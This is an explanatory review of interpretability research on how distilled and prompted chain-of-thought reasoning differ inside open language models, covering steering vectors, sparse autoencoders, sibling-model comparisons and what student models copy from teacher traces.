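# Distilled and prompted reasoning in open language models: what differs inside

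## Two routes to written-out reasoning, and the tools for looking inside

A language model is a neural network that produces text one token at a time, where a token is a word or a piece of one. Each token becomes part of the input for the next, so steps that a model writes before its answer can influence the answer. Researchers call these steps a chain of thought. A trace is one complete chain of thought, usually a long one.

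Anyone can download an open model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. There are two common ways to get such a model to write out its reasoning. A user can ask for steps in the prompt, which leaves the weights unchanged. A developer can instead use distillation, which changes the weights by training the model on long reasoning traces from a stronger model. Both methods produce step-by-step text, so researchers cannot tell from the text alone how much the underlying computation differs. To find out, they have to examine the values the network computes while producing the text.

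Most of this research uses models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters (weights) released in 2024 and 2025, because these models come in versions that share a starting point but differ in their later training. The leading models of late 2026 are stronger and mostly closed, and the findings may not hold for them.

### Asking for steps

The prompted route came first. The Chinese company DeepSeek summarizes its history in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), later published in *Nature*. Wei and colleagues (2022) improved models' scores on arithmetic, commonsense and symbolic problems by prompting them to write intermediate steps. Kojima and colleagues (2022) then got a similar effect without worked examples, by telling the model to think step by step.

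In the version with examples, the prompt contains a few solved problems with their steps written out, followed by the new problem, and the model continues the pattern. In the other version, a single added phrase gets the model to write out its steps. Neither changes the network's weights, so removing the extra text restores the original behaviour. Any difference between running the model with and without that text must start from the input, which makes prompting an unusually clean experiment.

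The kind of model being prompted still matters. A base model has only been pretrained, which means it has learned to continue text from a very large collection. An instruction-tuned model has been trained further to follow requests, often on data that include short worked solutions. Most studies of prompted reasoning use instruction-tuned models, so although a "prompted" model has not been trained on long reasoning traces, it may have been trained on shorter step-by-step solutions.

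### Training on a teacher's traces

In distillation, a model called the student learns from a stronger model called the teacher. The basic method is supervised fine-tuning, in which the student learns to predict each token of the teacher's text from the tokens before it. DeepSeek released the most widely studied students, the R1-Distill family, together with its reasoning model R1 in January 2025.

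The training set has 804,745 samples: 395,285 in mathematics, 211,129 in code, about 20,000 in science and logic, and 177,812 in general tasks such as writing and factual questions. For the reasoning part, DeepSeek sampled several responses per prompt, kept only the correct ones, and threw out traces that mixed languages or contained long paragraphs or blocks of code. These samples came from a checkpoint (a saved intermediate version) of R1 after its first round of reinforcement learning, so the teacher was a predecessor of the finished R1. For the general part, DeepSeek reused data from its earlier model DeepSeek-V3. For some of these tasks it prompted V3 to write a chain of thought before answering, so the best-known distillation data set contains some prompted reasoning.

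DeepSeek trained six open models on these data for two to three passes and stopped there. It left out reinforcement learning, although it expected that this would have improved the students considerably. Nor does it document any safety training for them, as *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025) points out, whereas R1 itself trained against a reward model for safety. The six students did not all start from the same kind of model:

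| Distilled model | Starting model | Kind of starting model |
|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | specialised in mathematics |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | specialised in mathematics |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | Qwen2.5-14B | general base model |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | Qwen2.5-32B | general base model |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | Llama-3.1-8B | general base model |
| R1-Distill-Llama-70B | Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | instruction-tuned model |

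### Reinforcement learning as the contrast

A model can also learn long reasoning without a teacher's traces to imitate. In reinforcement learning, it attempts a problem many times, a program scores the attempts, and training makes the better ones more likely. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero this way from a base model, with 16 attempts per question and rewards for a correct final answer and for the required format. Training subtracts the group's mean reward from each attempt's reward, then divides by the group's standard deviation. Suppose 4 of 16 attempts are correct and get a reward of 1, while the others get 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each correct attempt scores +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. The model is still given a fixed prompt telling it to reason before answering.

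The comparison is useful because both kinds of training produce models that write long traces. If an internal change appears in a distilled model but not in an RL-trained model from the same base, imitation is the more likely cause. If the change appears in both, the cause is more likely to be long reasoning itself. Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2026), in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, set up such a comparison with four R1-Distill models and four from Open-Reasoner-Zero, a family that learned to reason through reinforcement learning. Their ninth model, QwQ-32B, had both kinds of training. Such mixtures are common, and R1's own training alternated between fine-tuning and reinforcement learning.

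### Distilling small models in 2026

Distillation has become the usual way to train small reasoning models. According to *Scale or Reason?* (2025), the technical reports on DeepSeek-R1, Qwen3 and Mistral's Magistral all show better results for distillation than for reinforcement learning alone, though the margins vary widely. DeepSeek's distilled 32-billion-parameter model averaged 71.55, compared with 58.45 for the one trained by reinforcement learning alone. For Mistral's 24-billion-parameter models, the averages were 60.71 and 58.91.

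Since R1-Distill, the main change in distillation has been whose text the student trains on. R1-Distill students trained only on text from the teacher's side. In use, however, a student continues from its own text, including its mistakes, which may not resemble the teacher's traces. On-policy distillation addresses this mismatch by training the student on responses it writes itself. At every token of a response, the teacher computes a probability for each possible next token, and training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's.

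Alibaba's Qwen team combined the two methods for the smaller models in its Qwen3 family. According to the *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025), the team first fine-tuned these models on teacher outputs, then had them generate their own responses and trained them to match the probabilities of a larger Qwen3 model. This took about a tenth of the computing time of the four-stage training used for the flagship models. In October 2026, *Does Self-Distillation Improve Reasoning?* by Adhinarta, Wu and colleagues described on-policy distillation as an effective way to train small models and to merge several specialist models into one.

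The same paper examines a newer variant, self-distillation, which doesn't need a stronger model. The teacher is a copy of the student with extra information in its prompt, such as a reference solution or an error message. The student learns to match the copy's probabilities without seeing that information. Adhinarta and colleagues found that the reported gains often did not carry over to unseen problems.

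R1-Distill therefore uses the older, simpler method, so findings about it concern the imitation of fixed text. A student model that trains partly on its own output, as models do in reinforcement learning, may differ internally.

### Sibling models

To attribute an internal difference to training, researchers need siblings, models that share a base but had different later training. Meta's Llama-3.1-8B has three well-studied versions: the base model, the Instruct model and R1-Distill-Llama-8B. Instruct went through supervised instruction tuning and then preference training, which uses pairs of responses with one marked as better. DeepSeek trained R1-Distill-Llama-8B from the base model, not from Instruct, so neither of the two descends from the other. Sun, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Reasoning as Trajectories*, gave all three versions the same mathematics questions and used the same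 prompt and method of choosing tokens.

Olmo 3, from the Allen Institute for AI, provides a more complete set of related models, because its developers released the data and checkpoints from every stage. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) describe three branches in *Olmo 3*. The Think branch begins with fine-tuning on about 2.3 million examples, with reasoning traces mostly from QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1, and continues with preference training and reinforcement learning. The Instruct branch produces short answers without a reasoning trace. The RL-Zero branch applies reinforcement learning directly to the base model. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) uses 13 checkpoints of the 7-billion-parameter version: one base model, three stages each of Think and Instruct, and six RL-Zero models. Only the first Think checkpoint is a distilled model in the strict sense.

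Qwen3 can either think before answering or answer directly, using the same weights. Comparing these two modes avoids many of the problems of comparing two models. Users can turn thinking on or off with a flag in their message, and software can turn it off by placing an empty thinking block at the start of the reply.

### What else differs between siblings

None of these families isolates distillation perfectly. Olmo 3 Instruct, the "prompted" sibling of Think, was fine-tuned from the Think checkpoint, so it has also been through distillation. Ettinger and colleagues chose this start because it raised average scores by 3.3 points, and they saw no remnants of traces in the answers. The developers also deliberately included thinking traces in the last part of the base model's pretraining, so an RL-Zero model may draw on those traces. To guard against this problem in one reinforcement-learning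 experiment, DeepSeek chose Qwen2-Math-7B, which was released in August 2024, before the first public reasoning model.

Qwen3's thinking switch raises a related difficulty, because a model with thinking off still has the weights of one that learned to write long traces. *Interactive-Policy Distillation with Bidirectional Propose-and-Verify* (2026) uses Qwen3 base models as students for this reason. If a student with thinking off improves, it may have learned from its teacher or returned to a thinking mode it already had. Adhinarta and colleagues attribute much of one self-distillation method's reported gain to this return to thinking mode.

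A more ordinary error is to compare a distilled model with the wrong starting model. Comparing R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B with the general Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, for example, mixes the effect of R1's traces with that of extra training in mathematics. This mistake is easy to make. *Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors* (Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues, 2025) lists its smallest baseline as Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B in the text but as Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct in the corresponding chart's legend.

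Models also differ in their chat templates, the fixed special markers placed around a user's message and the model's reply. Base models often get plain text, instruction-tuned models get their own template, and reasoning models get one with a separate block for thinking. An internal difference near the start of the reply may therefore come from the template alone. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* controls for this by running the Think checkpoints with an empty thinking block, which changes the format but not the weights. Sun and colleagues instead gave their three Llama models one common prompt. That removes the template problem, but the prompt requires every step to begin with the word "Step", which probably suits Llama Instruct better than R1-Distill. Llama Instruct numbers its steps this way in 64.5% of its answers even when the prompt sets no format, whereas R1-Distill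 was trained on conversational traces.

Preference training affects tone, refusals and length, and it differed between the sibling models. Llama Instruct had some, while R1-Distill-Llama-8B had none. Both main branches of Olmo 3 had it, but with different aims. To keep Instruct brief, Ettinger and colleagues limited how much longer the preferred chat responses could be than the rejected ones, so some of the length gap between Think and Instruct may be unrelated to reasoning traces.

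Length is perhaps the hardest of these differences to remove, because it is also part of what distillation is meant to produce. In the 2025 paper by Venhoff and colleagues, five R1-Distill models averaged 27.6 sentences per response, compared with 14.4 for five baseline models. The gap is probably wider on hard problems, given that DeepSeek's training samples averaged 5,355 tokens. A longer trace gives the network more computation before it answers. It also shifts any average over tokens towards late positions, which can differ from early ones in ways unrelated to reasoning.

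### Reading activations and changing them

All these models are transformers, networks built from a stack of layers. At each token the network keeps a vector of numbers, the residual stream, which has 1,536 entries in Qwen2.5-1.5B. Every layer takes this vector as input and adds its result to it. Part of that result comes from attention heads, components that bring in information from earlier tokens. After the last layer, the network converts the vector into probabilities for the next token. The values at a particular layer and token are called activations. A direction is a line through the space of possible activations along which some property varies, such as how uncertain the text sounds.

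A linear probe is a simple classifier that tests whether a model's activations carry information about a given property. Researchers collect activations with known labels, fit a weight for each entry, and check whether the weighted sum predicts the label on new examples. High accuracy means the property can be decoded from the activations. A good study also includes a control, as when Sun and colleagues retrained their probe on shuffled labels and its accuracy fell to 0.59.

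To change behaviour rather than predict it, researchers often use a steering vector, which they add to the residual stream while the model generates text. The commonest recipe is the difference of means. Take one set of examples with the behaviour, D₊, and one without it, D₋, and compute

u = (mean activation over D₊) − (mean activation over D₋).

If adding u produces more of the behaviour and subtracting it produces less, the behaviour is steerable. When no matched set without the behaviour exists, researchers can use the whole data set as D₋, as Venhoff and colleagues did in their 2025 experiments. They also rescaled each vector to the length of the average activation at its layer, so that the strength of the steering did not depend on how they chose the examples.

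A sparse autoencoder is a small network that represents each activation as a combination of a few features from a learned dictionary, then rebuilds the activation from them as closely as it can. Unlike probes and steering vectors, it does not need a property named in advance. Researchers name each feature afterwards by looking at the text that activates it most. Dictionaries are usually very large, but in their 2026 paper Venhoff and colleagues allowed only 5 to 50 features, to find broad types of reasoning step. Retraining with a different random seed can produce a different dictionary. In a test of one of their small dictionaries, about 93% of features reappeared, compared with roughly 30% in earlier work on large ones.

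A crosscoder extends this idea to two models at once. It learns a shared dictionary from the activations of both, with a separate set of vectors for reconstructing each model's activations. The models share a feature if it contributes to both reconstructions. If a feature's vector is close to zero for the base model and large for the fine-tuned one, fine-tuning may have added that feature.

In ablation, researchers set a component's output to zero or to its average, or delete the part of an activation that lies along one direction, and then measure what the model can no longer do. Activation patching, a related method, replaces an activation with the corresponding one from a contrasting example. Ablation tests whether a behaviour depends on a component, while steering tests whether pushing activations in a chosen direction is enough to produce the behaviour. The two methods can give different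 results, for example when another component takes over the role of the ablated one.

### A worked example in two dimensions

Suppose activations have only two coordinates. The mean activation is (6, 4) over many prompts that ask for step-by-step reasoning, and (2, 1) over prompts that ask the model to answer at once. The activations for individual prompts lie close to their group's mean. The difference of means is (6, 4) − (2, 1) = (4, 3).

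Suppose also that the later layers respond only to the second coordinate, and that the model writes out steps whenever this exceeds 3. The first coordinate is a leftover of the prompt's wording with no effect on the output. A probe does not need to respect that distinction. The rule "first coordinate above 4" sorts every prompt correctly. The table shows what happens to a prompt of the "answer at once" kind under different additions:

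| Added vector | New activation | Probe's output | Model's behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | (2, 1) | answer at once | answers at once |
| (4, 3), the difference of means | (6, 4) | step by step | writes steps |
| (4, 0), the probe's direction | (6, 1) | step by step | answers at once |
| (0, 3), the direction that matters | (2, 4) | answer at once | writes steps |

In the third row, the probe's output has flipped without any change in behaviour, so the property can be decoded perfectly along the first coordinate but not steered along it. The difference of means works because part of it happens to point along the second coordinate. The rest is irrelevant to the behaviour. In a real model it could reflect the chat template or the length of the trace, which is how differences between siblings get into steering vectors.

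Failed steering can also mislead, because a vector can have the right direction but be too short to change the model's behaviour. If the whole data set replaces D₋ and the two groups are equally large, the comparison mean is (4, 2.5) and the vector shrinks to (2, 1.5), with its direction unchanged. Adding it gives (4, 2.5), which is still below the threshold, so the model still answers at once. Rescaled to the length of the average activation, about 4.7, the vector becomes roughly (3.8, 2.8) and the behaviour changes.

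Like the probe, a sparse autoencoder may find directions that don't drive behaviour, because it learns the ones that account for most of the variation in the activations. Venhoff and colleagues (2026) therefore used the autoencoder only to sort reasoning steps into categories. They then trained a separate steering vector for each category so that adding it to the base model made the reasoning model's next token more likely.

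## What a step-by-step prompt changes inside a model

A prompt that asks for steps can improve an answer in two ways. It can make the model begin by working on a solution instead of stating a result, and later tokens can then draw on the steps already written. *Opening the Black Box* (2026), a survey of research on multi-step reasoning, describes "iteration heads", attention heads that attend to the model's own earlier tokens and carry interim results forward. If the prompt matters mainly because it changes how the response begins, an edit to the activations could replace the prompt, and the model would then write its own steps and use them as usual.

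### Subtracting one prompt from another

Zhang and Viteri (2024), in *Uncovering Latent Chain of Thought Vectors in Large Language Models*, tried this with a steering vector. They collected about 300 questions, a third of them from GSM8K, a benchmark of grade-school word problems in mathematics. They put each question to the model twice, once with an instruction to think step by step and once with an instruction to answer immediately. For each question q they averaged the activations a_t at one layer over the token positions t, then subtracted:

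v(q) = mean over t of a_t(q, "step by step") − mean over t of a_t(q, "immediately")

The steering vector v is the average of v(q) over all questions. Zhang and Viteri added c·v to the residual stream of a model whose prompt did not ask for steps. The number c sets the strength of the steering. They added the vector either once, while the model read the prompt, or at every generated token with a much smaller c.

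Llama 3 8B Instruct solved 79.2% of GSM8K problems with a single vector addition and 73.9% with a step-by-step prompt. Across four benchmarks, it averaged 71.5% with the vector and 69.8% with the prompt. Mistral 7B Instruct averaged 51.2% with the vector and 50.1% with the prompt.

These results show that the vector can match the prompt, but not how much the vector contributed, because Zhang and Viteri give no scores for the models with neither the vector nor the prompt. Instruction-tuned models often write steps without being asked. In one of the GSM8K examples, the unsteered Mistral model works through numbered steps, and its only mistake is counting one team per school instead of two. *Improving Reasoning Performance in Large Language Models via Representation Engineering* (2025) reports gains from similar vectors in Pythia and Mistral models.

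### Starting the steps at the first token

He, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Triggering Chain-of-Thought via Latent Feature Interventions in Large Language Models*, looked for a smaller cause. They used a sparse autoencoder at one middle-to-late layer of each model and recorded every feature's activation at the first generated token, for 1,000 GSM8K training questions. Each feature k received a score:

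Δ_k = (mean activation under a step-by-step prompt) − (mean activation under a direct prompt)

He and colleagues took the features with the largest differences as candidates. They raised each one separately while the model ran under the direct prompt, and kept those that consistently helped. To raise a feature, they added 15 to 70 times its average absolute activation, depending on the model. They then decoded the edited and unedited features and added only the difference to the residual stream, which keeps the autoencoder's reconstruction errors out of the model. They made this edit only at the first generated token.

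One feature was enough in each of the two Llama models, while the Qwen3 models needed five and the Gemma models ten. The table gives accuracy in per cent for the direct prompt, the direct prompt with the edit, and the step-by-step prompt, in that order. In the logic task, from BIG-Bench Hard (BBH), the model has to work out the order of three objects. GPQA consists of graduate-level science questions with four options.

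| Model | GSM8K | Logic task (BBH) | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 24.5 / 73.3 / 79.3 | 50.8 / 61.6 / 77.2 | 28.7 / 28.2 / 20.7 |
| Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | 46.7 / 88.8 / 96.1 | 94.0 / 93.6 / 100.0 | 41.9 / 44.9 / 19.7 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 7.9 / 60.6 / 59.7 | 39.6 / 66.4 / 82.8 | 26.7 / 24.7 / 15.6 |
| Qwen3-4B | 34.5 / 60.0 / 61.1 | 83.2 / 88.4 / 98.8 | 32.8 / 27.7 / 18.8 |
| Gemma-3-4B-Instruct | 8.4 / 74.0 / 78.1 | 59.6 / 65.6 / 50.0 | 30.8 / 21.7 / 26.2 |
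| Gemma-3-12B-Instruct | 18.2 / 70.9 / 92.7 | 86.4 / 95.6 / 95.2 | 32.3 / 33.3 / 24.4 |

On GSM8K, the edit closed between 71% and 102% of the gap between direct and step-by-step prompting. When He and colleagues instead raised randomly chosen features in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, accuracy averaged only 26.1%. On the logic task, the edit usually closed less of the gap; in the same model, for example, it closed 41%.

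A limit on response length is a likelier cause of the GPQA results than the one He and colleagues give, which is that the benchmark depends little on multi-step reasoning. When prompted for steps, five of the six models scored below the 25% expected from guessing. The two Qwen3 models averaged 508 and 510 tokens per response with hardly any spread, which suggests that generation stopped at about 512 tokens, often before the model had given an answer. If the same limit applied on GSM8K, where Qwen3-4B averaged 421 tokens under the step-by-step prompt, it would have lowered the prompted scores and made steering look closer to prompting than it is.

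The Qwen3 results also need caution because Qwen3's developers trained its smaller models on a teacher's outputs. Only the Llama and Gemma results come from models without known training on long traces. The edit made the Qwen3 models start writing steps even though the prompt contained the switch that turns thinking off.

He and colleagues built an ordinary difference-of-means vector from the last token of the prompt. With it, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct scored 68.4% on GSM8K, almost as high as with the feature. Gemma-3-4B reached only 16.2%, and the vector had no effect in Qwen3-4B. Zhang and Viteri's success with a Llama model may therefore be weak evidence about other model families.

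### What the feature responds to

In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) give reasons to be cautious about calling such a feature a reasoning feature. They selected features that were more active on reasoning text than on other text, in 22 combinations of model, layer and data set. Inserting a few words associated with the features into ordinary text activated 45% to 90% of them. For the rest, a language model wrote text that contained no reasoning but activated them, and paraphrases of reasoning that did not activate them.

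He et al. give partial evidence that the Llama feature does not detect connecting words such as "First", "Next" and "Therefore". They chose their features at the first generated token, before the model had written any such words. They also tried a prompt that asked for these words but no calculation, and it activated the feature even less than the direct prompt did.

The edit may still do little more than choose the opening word. In an example from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, it changed the likeliest first token from an answer-like one, such as a number or a dollar sign, to "Let". An opening word can have a large effect. In *Small Vectors, Big Effects*, Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning to train a single vector at the last layer of Qwen2.5-Math-7B, and it acted mainly by making "To" more likely as the first token. Adding "To" to the prompt without the vector raised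 accuracy by 10 to 11 points, about three quarters of the vector's gain. Timing results from He and colleagues fit this account. Raising the single Llama feature worked at the first token but lost most of its effect when they delayed it.

There is less evidence that the prompt itself works through this feature. Over 200 GSM8K samples, the feature's highest activation in the first 20 tokens averaged 0.10 under the step-by-step prompt and 0.01 under the direct prompt, and its correlation with prompt type was only 0.14. The standard deviation under the step-by-step prompt was 0.41, four times the mean, so the feature was probably inactive in most of those responses. Strongly raising the feature's activation is enough to start step-by-step reasoning, but a prompt may usually start it in another way. The feature's activation also did not predict whether the answer was correct.

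He and colleagues ran the opposite experiment in Qwen3-4B, suppressing 25 candidate features throughout the prompt and the response. Accuracy on GSM8K under the step-by-step prompt fell from 61.1% to 12.1%, while the average response grew from 421 to 479 tokens. Suppressing features that only started the steps should have brought back short answers, so these features may also carry something the calculation needs. Alternatively, the edit may damage the model in general. Suppressing 25 random features would help distinguish these explanations, but the researchers used random features only as a control for steering.

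### The same kind of trigger in a distilled model

He and colleagues also tested R1-Distill-Llama-8B, which has the same base model as Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The table below shows accuracy in per cent, with the average number of generated tokens in brackets.

| Benchmark | Model | Direct prompt | Direct prompt with edit | Chain of thought |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | Instruct | 24.5 (17) | 73.3 (83) | 79.3 (234) |
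| GSM8K | R1-Distill | 36.8 (66) | 74.8 (651) | 77.4 (694) |
| Logic task (BBH) | Instruct | 50.8 (3) | 61.6 (53) | 77.2 (146) |
| Logic task (BBH) | R1-Distill | 41.6 (26) | 96.4 (294) | 98.4 (495) |
| GPQA | Instruct | 28.7 (2) | 28.2 (43) | 20.7 (423) |
| GPQA | R1-Distill | 34.3 (105) | 41.4 (3,742) | 42.9 (3,573) |

The distilled model can also answer immediately, and a similar edit makes it start reasoning. The edit closed 94% of the gap on GSM8K, 96% on the logic task and 83% on GPQA. These results come from one distilled model and one kind of edit, so they do not show how far steering works in distilled models generally.

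After the edit, the Instruct model wrote 83 tokens per GSM8K problem and the distilled model wrote 651, with almost the same accuracy. The edit determines whether the model starts to reason, but the kind of text that follows depends on the model's training. On GPQA, the chain of thought did improve accuracy. R1-Distill averaged more than 3,500 tokens there, so it cannot have been under a 512-token limit.

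### Directions that lead straight to the answer

In other experiments, researchers reuse activations from a finished chain of thought so that the model can answer without writing most of its reasoning. Mehrafarin, Parekh and Konstas (2026), in *When Chain-of-Thought Fails, the Solution Hides in the Hidden States*, ran Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on GSM8K with a step-by-step prompt and stored the activations. They then asked each question again with a prompt that allowed only the answer, and replaced the activation at the last prompt token with one from the chain. At least one replacement produced the correct answer for 99.5% of the questions, compared with 84.6% for the chain itself.

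That figure counts a question as solved if any one of a very large number of replacements works. Individual replacements succeeded far less often, about 34% of the time for tokens in the first quarter of the chain and 22% for those in the last quarter. The content of the activation mattered. When Mehrafarin and colleagues swapped successful replacements for random vectors of the same length, only 20.7% still worked.

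In a follow-up, Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, turned such outcomes into a direction for each question. They averaged the activations that had led to the correct answer (c₊) and those that had not (c₋), then computed

d = c₊ − 0.5 c₋

Before generation began, the researchers rotated the last activation of the direct prompt to point along the direction d, without changing its length. Across 25 tasks, this raised Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's mean accuracy from 46% to 85%, compared with 69% under step-by-step prompting. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's rose from 52% to 86%, compared with 77% under step-by-step prompting. Both models wrote about 19 tokens per question after the rotation, whereas with the step-by-step prompt Llama wrote 197 and Qwen wrote 245.

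The directions did not generalise from one question to another. When Mehrafarin and Konstas averaged them over all the questions in a task and applied the average to those same questions, accuracy was 46% in the Llama model and 50% in the Qwen model, no better than with the direct prompt.

No one could reach 85% on new questions this way, because building the direction d requires a chain that the model has already written and the correct answer, which is used to sort the activations. When Mehrafarin and Konstas trained a regression model to predict d from the direct prompt alone, accuracy stayed at the direct prompt's level. For many questions, d may simply encode the answer, since 22 of the 25 tasks are yes/no, true/false or multiple choice. On true-or-false expressions, the Llama model reached 100% with three tokens per question.

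### Why a shared trigger and question-specific directions can coexist

The edit by He and colleagues raises the same features for every question, so it contains no information about the particular problem, and the model still has to work out the solution by writing it. Mehrafarin and Konstas take their directions from a solution the model has already written. Those directions contain part of that work, so the model then needs to write only a few tokens.

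Each direction can be written as d_q = s + r_q, where s is common to all questions in a task and r_q is specific to question q. Averaging over many questions removes the benefit because the r_q largely cancel, leaving s. If s only pushes the model to start calculating, the average should help only where the direct prompt fails to elicit calculation. In both models, the averaged direction raised accuracy by more than ten points on only two tasks, GSM8K and a set of multi-step arithmetic expressions, which are also the tasks where step-by-step prompting helped most. In the Llama model, accuracy rose from 9% to 32% on GSM8K and from 0% to 48% on multi-step arithmetic.

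The earlier replacement experiments are consistent with this. Mehrafarin and colleagues searched for one position and layer that would work across many questions, still taking the activation from each question's own chain. When the model had room to write, it solved 71% to 80% of the questions with activations from the best location in the first quarter of the chain, and no more than 24% with activations from any location in the later quarters. When they allowed fewer than 25 tokens, activations from the last quarter did best, but only after a search over 50 or more locations. Activations near the start of a chain seem to help start a solution in a similar way across questions, whereas those near the end are closer to an answer and vary more between questions.

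The question-specific directions did not remove writing altogether. With them, the Llama model still wrote 39 tokens per GSM8K problem, mostly bare calculation.

### Short solutions and long traces

In an instruction-tuned model, a trigger usually starts only short step-by-step reasoning. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct generates 83 tokens per problem, which leaves little room to abandon an approach or recheck a result, and higher accuracy on grade-school problems requires neither. The results of He and colleagues therefore do not show that their trigger can start long, self-correcting reasoning in a model that has not learned it.

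In models with that training, a single word can start step-by-step reasoning. In *Mid-Think*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran Qwen3-8B on MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems. With thinking off, the model scored 83.2% and used "wait" 2,082 times. When they removed the thinking tags and began the reply with "Okay", it scored 94.1% and used "wait" 80,272 times, almost the same as in its normal thinking mode.

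Yang and colleagues attribute the influence of "Okay" to the training data, in which reasoning traces commonly begin with that word. In DASD-4B-Thinking, whose traces begin with "We need", they found that later tokens attended most to "We" instead. Such a word can set off long stretches of rechecking because the model was trained on traces that begin with it and contain such rechecking. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct has no known training of this kind, and its "Let" leads to a few lines of arithmetic.

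## What a student model copies from its teacher's traces

A prompt leaves a model to continue in its own way. Distillation gives the model a finished text and adjusts its weights to make that text more likely. For a question x and a teacher's trace with tokens y₁ to y_T, the student's loss is

L = −Σₜ log p(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

where p is the probability that the student gives to the teacher's next token. Researchers call this the cross-entropy loss.

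### One trace, token by token

A teacher might answer the question "What is 17 × 6?" with the trace "10 × 6 = 60 and 7 × 6 = 42, so the total is 92. Wait, 60 + 42 is 102." The table uses invented but plausible probabilities for a student before training, and treats each number as one token. The last column shows how strongly training pushes up the token's score, which the network converts into a probability. For cross-entropy, this push is 1 − p, where p is the student's probability for the token.

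| Teacher's token | Student's probability p | Loss, −ln p | Push, 1 − p |
|---|---|---|---|
| "60" | 0.98 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| "92" | 0.05 | 3.00 | 0.95 |
| "Wait" | 0.01 | 4.61 | 0.99 |
| "102" | 0.97 | 0.03 | 0.03 |

Nearly all the loss comes from the mistake and the word that begins the correction, "Wait". The student would have got the other arithmetic right anyway, so training barely changes it. Because the loss treats correct and incorrect tokens alike, the student also becomes more likely to write the mistaken "92". Ideally, it learns to write "Wait" after a wrong total, but it could instead learn to write "Wait" now and then, whether or not the total is wrong, which would also lower the loss.

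Measurements on real traces show the same imbalance. Li, Xi and colleagues (2026), in *On the Role of Reasoning Patterns in the Generalization Discrepancy*, trained Qwen3-8B on traces from R1-0528, an updated version of R1. The average loss on words such as "Perhaps" and "Another" fell from 3.54 to 1.53, meaning their typical probability rose from 3% to 22%. About 75% of all tokens ended with a loss below 0.1.

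In *Facts Don't Speak Louder than Words*, Yu, Liang and colleagues (2026) replaced the loss −log p with −p to give unlikely tokens less weight. The push then becomes p(1 − p), which is 0.01 for the "Wait" in the table. When the training data were short solutions averaging 426 tokens, the change raised Qwen3-4B-Base's average on five mathematics benchmarks from 22.8% to 37.4%. When they were thinking traces averaging 9,062 tokens, it lowered the average from 45.6% to 40.5%. Yu and colleagues attribute the reversal to the frequent changes of direction in long traces, which are hard for the student to predict.

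### Text the student would rarely write

A step-by-step prompt mostly produces continuations that are already likely for the model in that context. If the model almost never writes "Wait", prompting it for steps will usually not make it recheck them. Training on a teacher's traces doesn't have this limit, because the traces supply the token and the training signal is strongest where the student gives that token the lowest probability.

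Training on a teacher's traces can greatly lengthen a student's responses and increase its use of words like "Wait" and "Alternatively". Li, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations*, tested Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on AIME 2024, a set of 30 problems from an American high-school competition. The model averaged 825 tokens per response and used no such words. After training on 4,618 traces from QwQ-32B-Preview, it averaged 15,902 tokens and 261 such words per response. These counts can't show whether training creates new mechanisms or makes more use of those the base model already has.

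*Why Distillation can Outperform Zero-RL* also finds that a distilled model's word choice closely resembles that of its teacher, R1. In *Where Did This Sentence Come From?*, Liu, Yan and colleagues (2025) studied whole sentences. They had distilled models respond to new problems, then compared the probabilities that the teacher, the original student and the distilled model gave to each sentence in the responses. If the teacher's probability was clearly higher than the original student's, they classed the sentence as coming from the teacher. If the teacher and the original student gave similar probabilities but the distilled model gave a different one, usually higher, they classed the sentence as boosted.

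Teacher sentences and boosted sentences together made up more than 70% of sentences on average in R1-Distill-Qwen-7B and two other distilled models. Teacher sentences were most common early on, where the models analyse the question and plan. The share of boosted sentences is probably somewhat inflated, because a sentence sampled from the distilled model tends to have a high probability in that model. In the smaller models, boosted sentences were also more common in wrong responses than in correct ones, so distillation may strengthen some patterns that don't help.

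In *Distilling the Essence*, Chen, Kothapalli and colleagues (2025) varied which part of the training text counted towards the loss. Qwen3 students learned about as much from the chain of thought alone as from the whole text, and least from the final answer alone. Training on only the first half of each text kept about 91% of the accuracy, while training on only the second half did much worse. However, that comparison is uneven because removing the first half also removed the question.

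### Wrong contents and scrambled order

To find out what in a trace matters, Li, Cao and colleagues damaged the 4,618 QwQ traces in different ways and trained a new student on each version. To change the order, they first had a language model split the traces into steps wherever the reasoning changed course. They left the separate final solution after each trace intact. For the traces with wrong answers, they used an equally large set of QwQ's failed attempts. The table gives average accuracy on four mathematics benchmarks and the share of the original 9.6-point gain that remained.

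| Training traces | Accuracy (%) | Gain kept |
|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 56.7 | – |
| Intact | 66.3 | 100% |
| Wrong final answers | 63.1 | 67% |
| 50% of digits random | 64.2 | 78% |
| 70% of digits random | 62.0 | 55% |
| All digits random | 2.7 | none |
| No words like "Wait" | 63.0 | 66% |
| All steps shuffled | 56.1 | none |
| All steps deleted | 49.5 | none |
| All steps swapped for steps from other traces | 44.5 | none |

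Li, Cao and colleagues conclude that structure matters and that the contents of individual steps have minimal impact. The second claim is too strong, since wrong answers in the traces reduce the student's gain by 3.2 points, or a third. The measurement is also rough, because 2.5 of those points come from three AIME problems.

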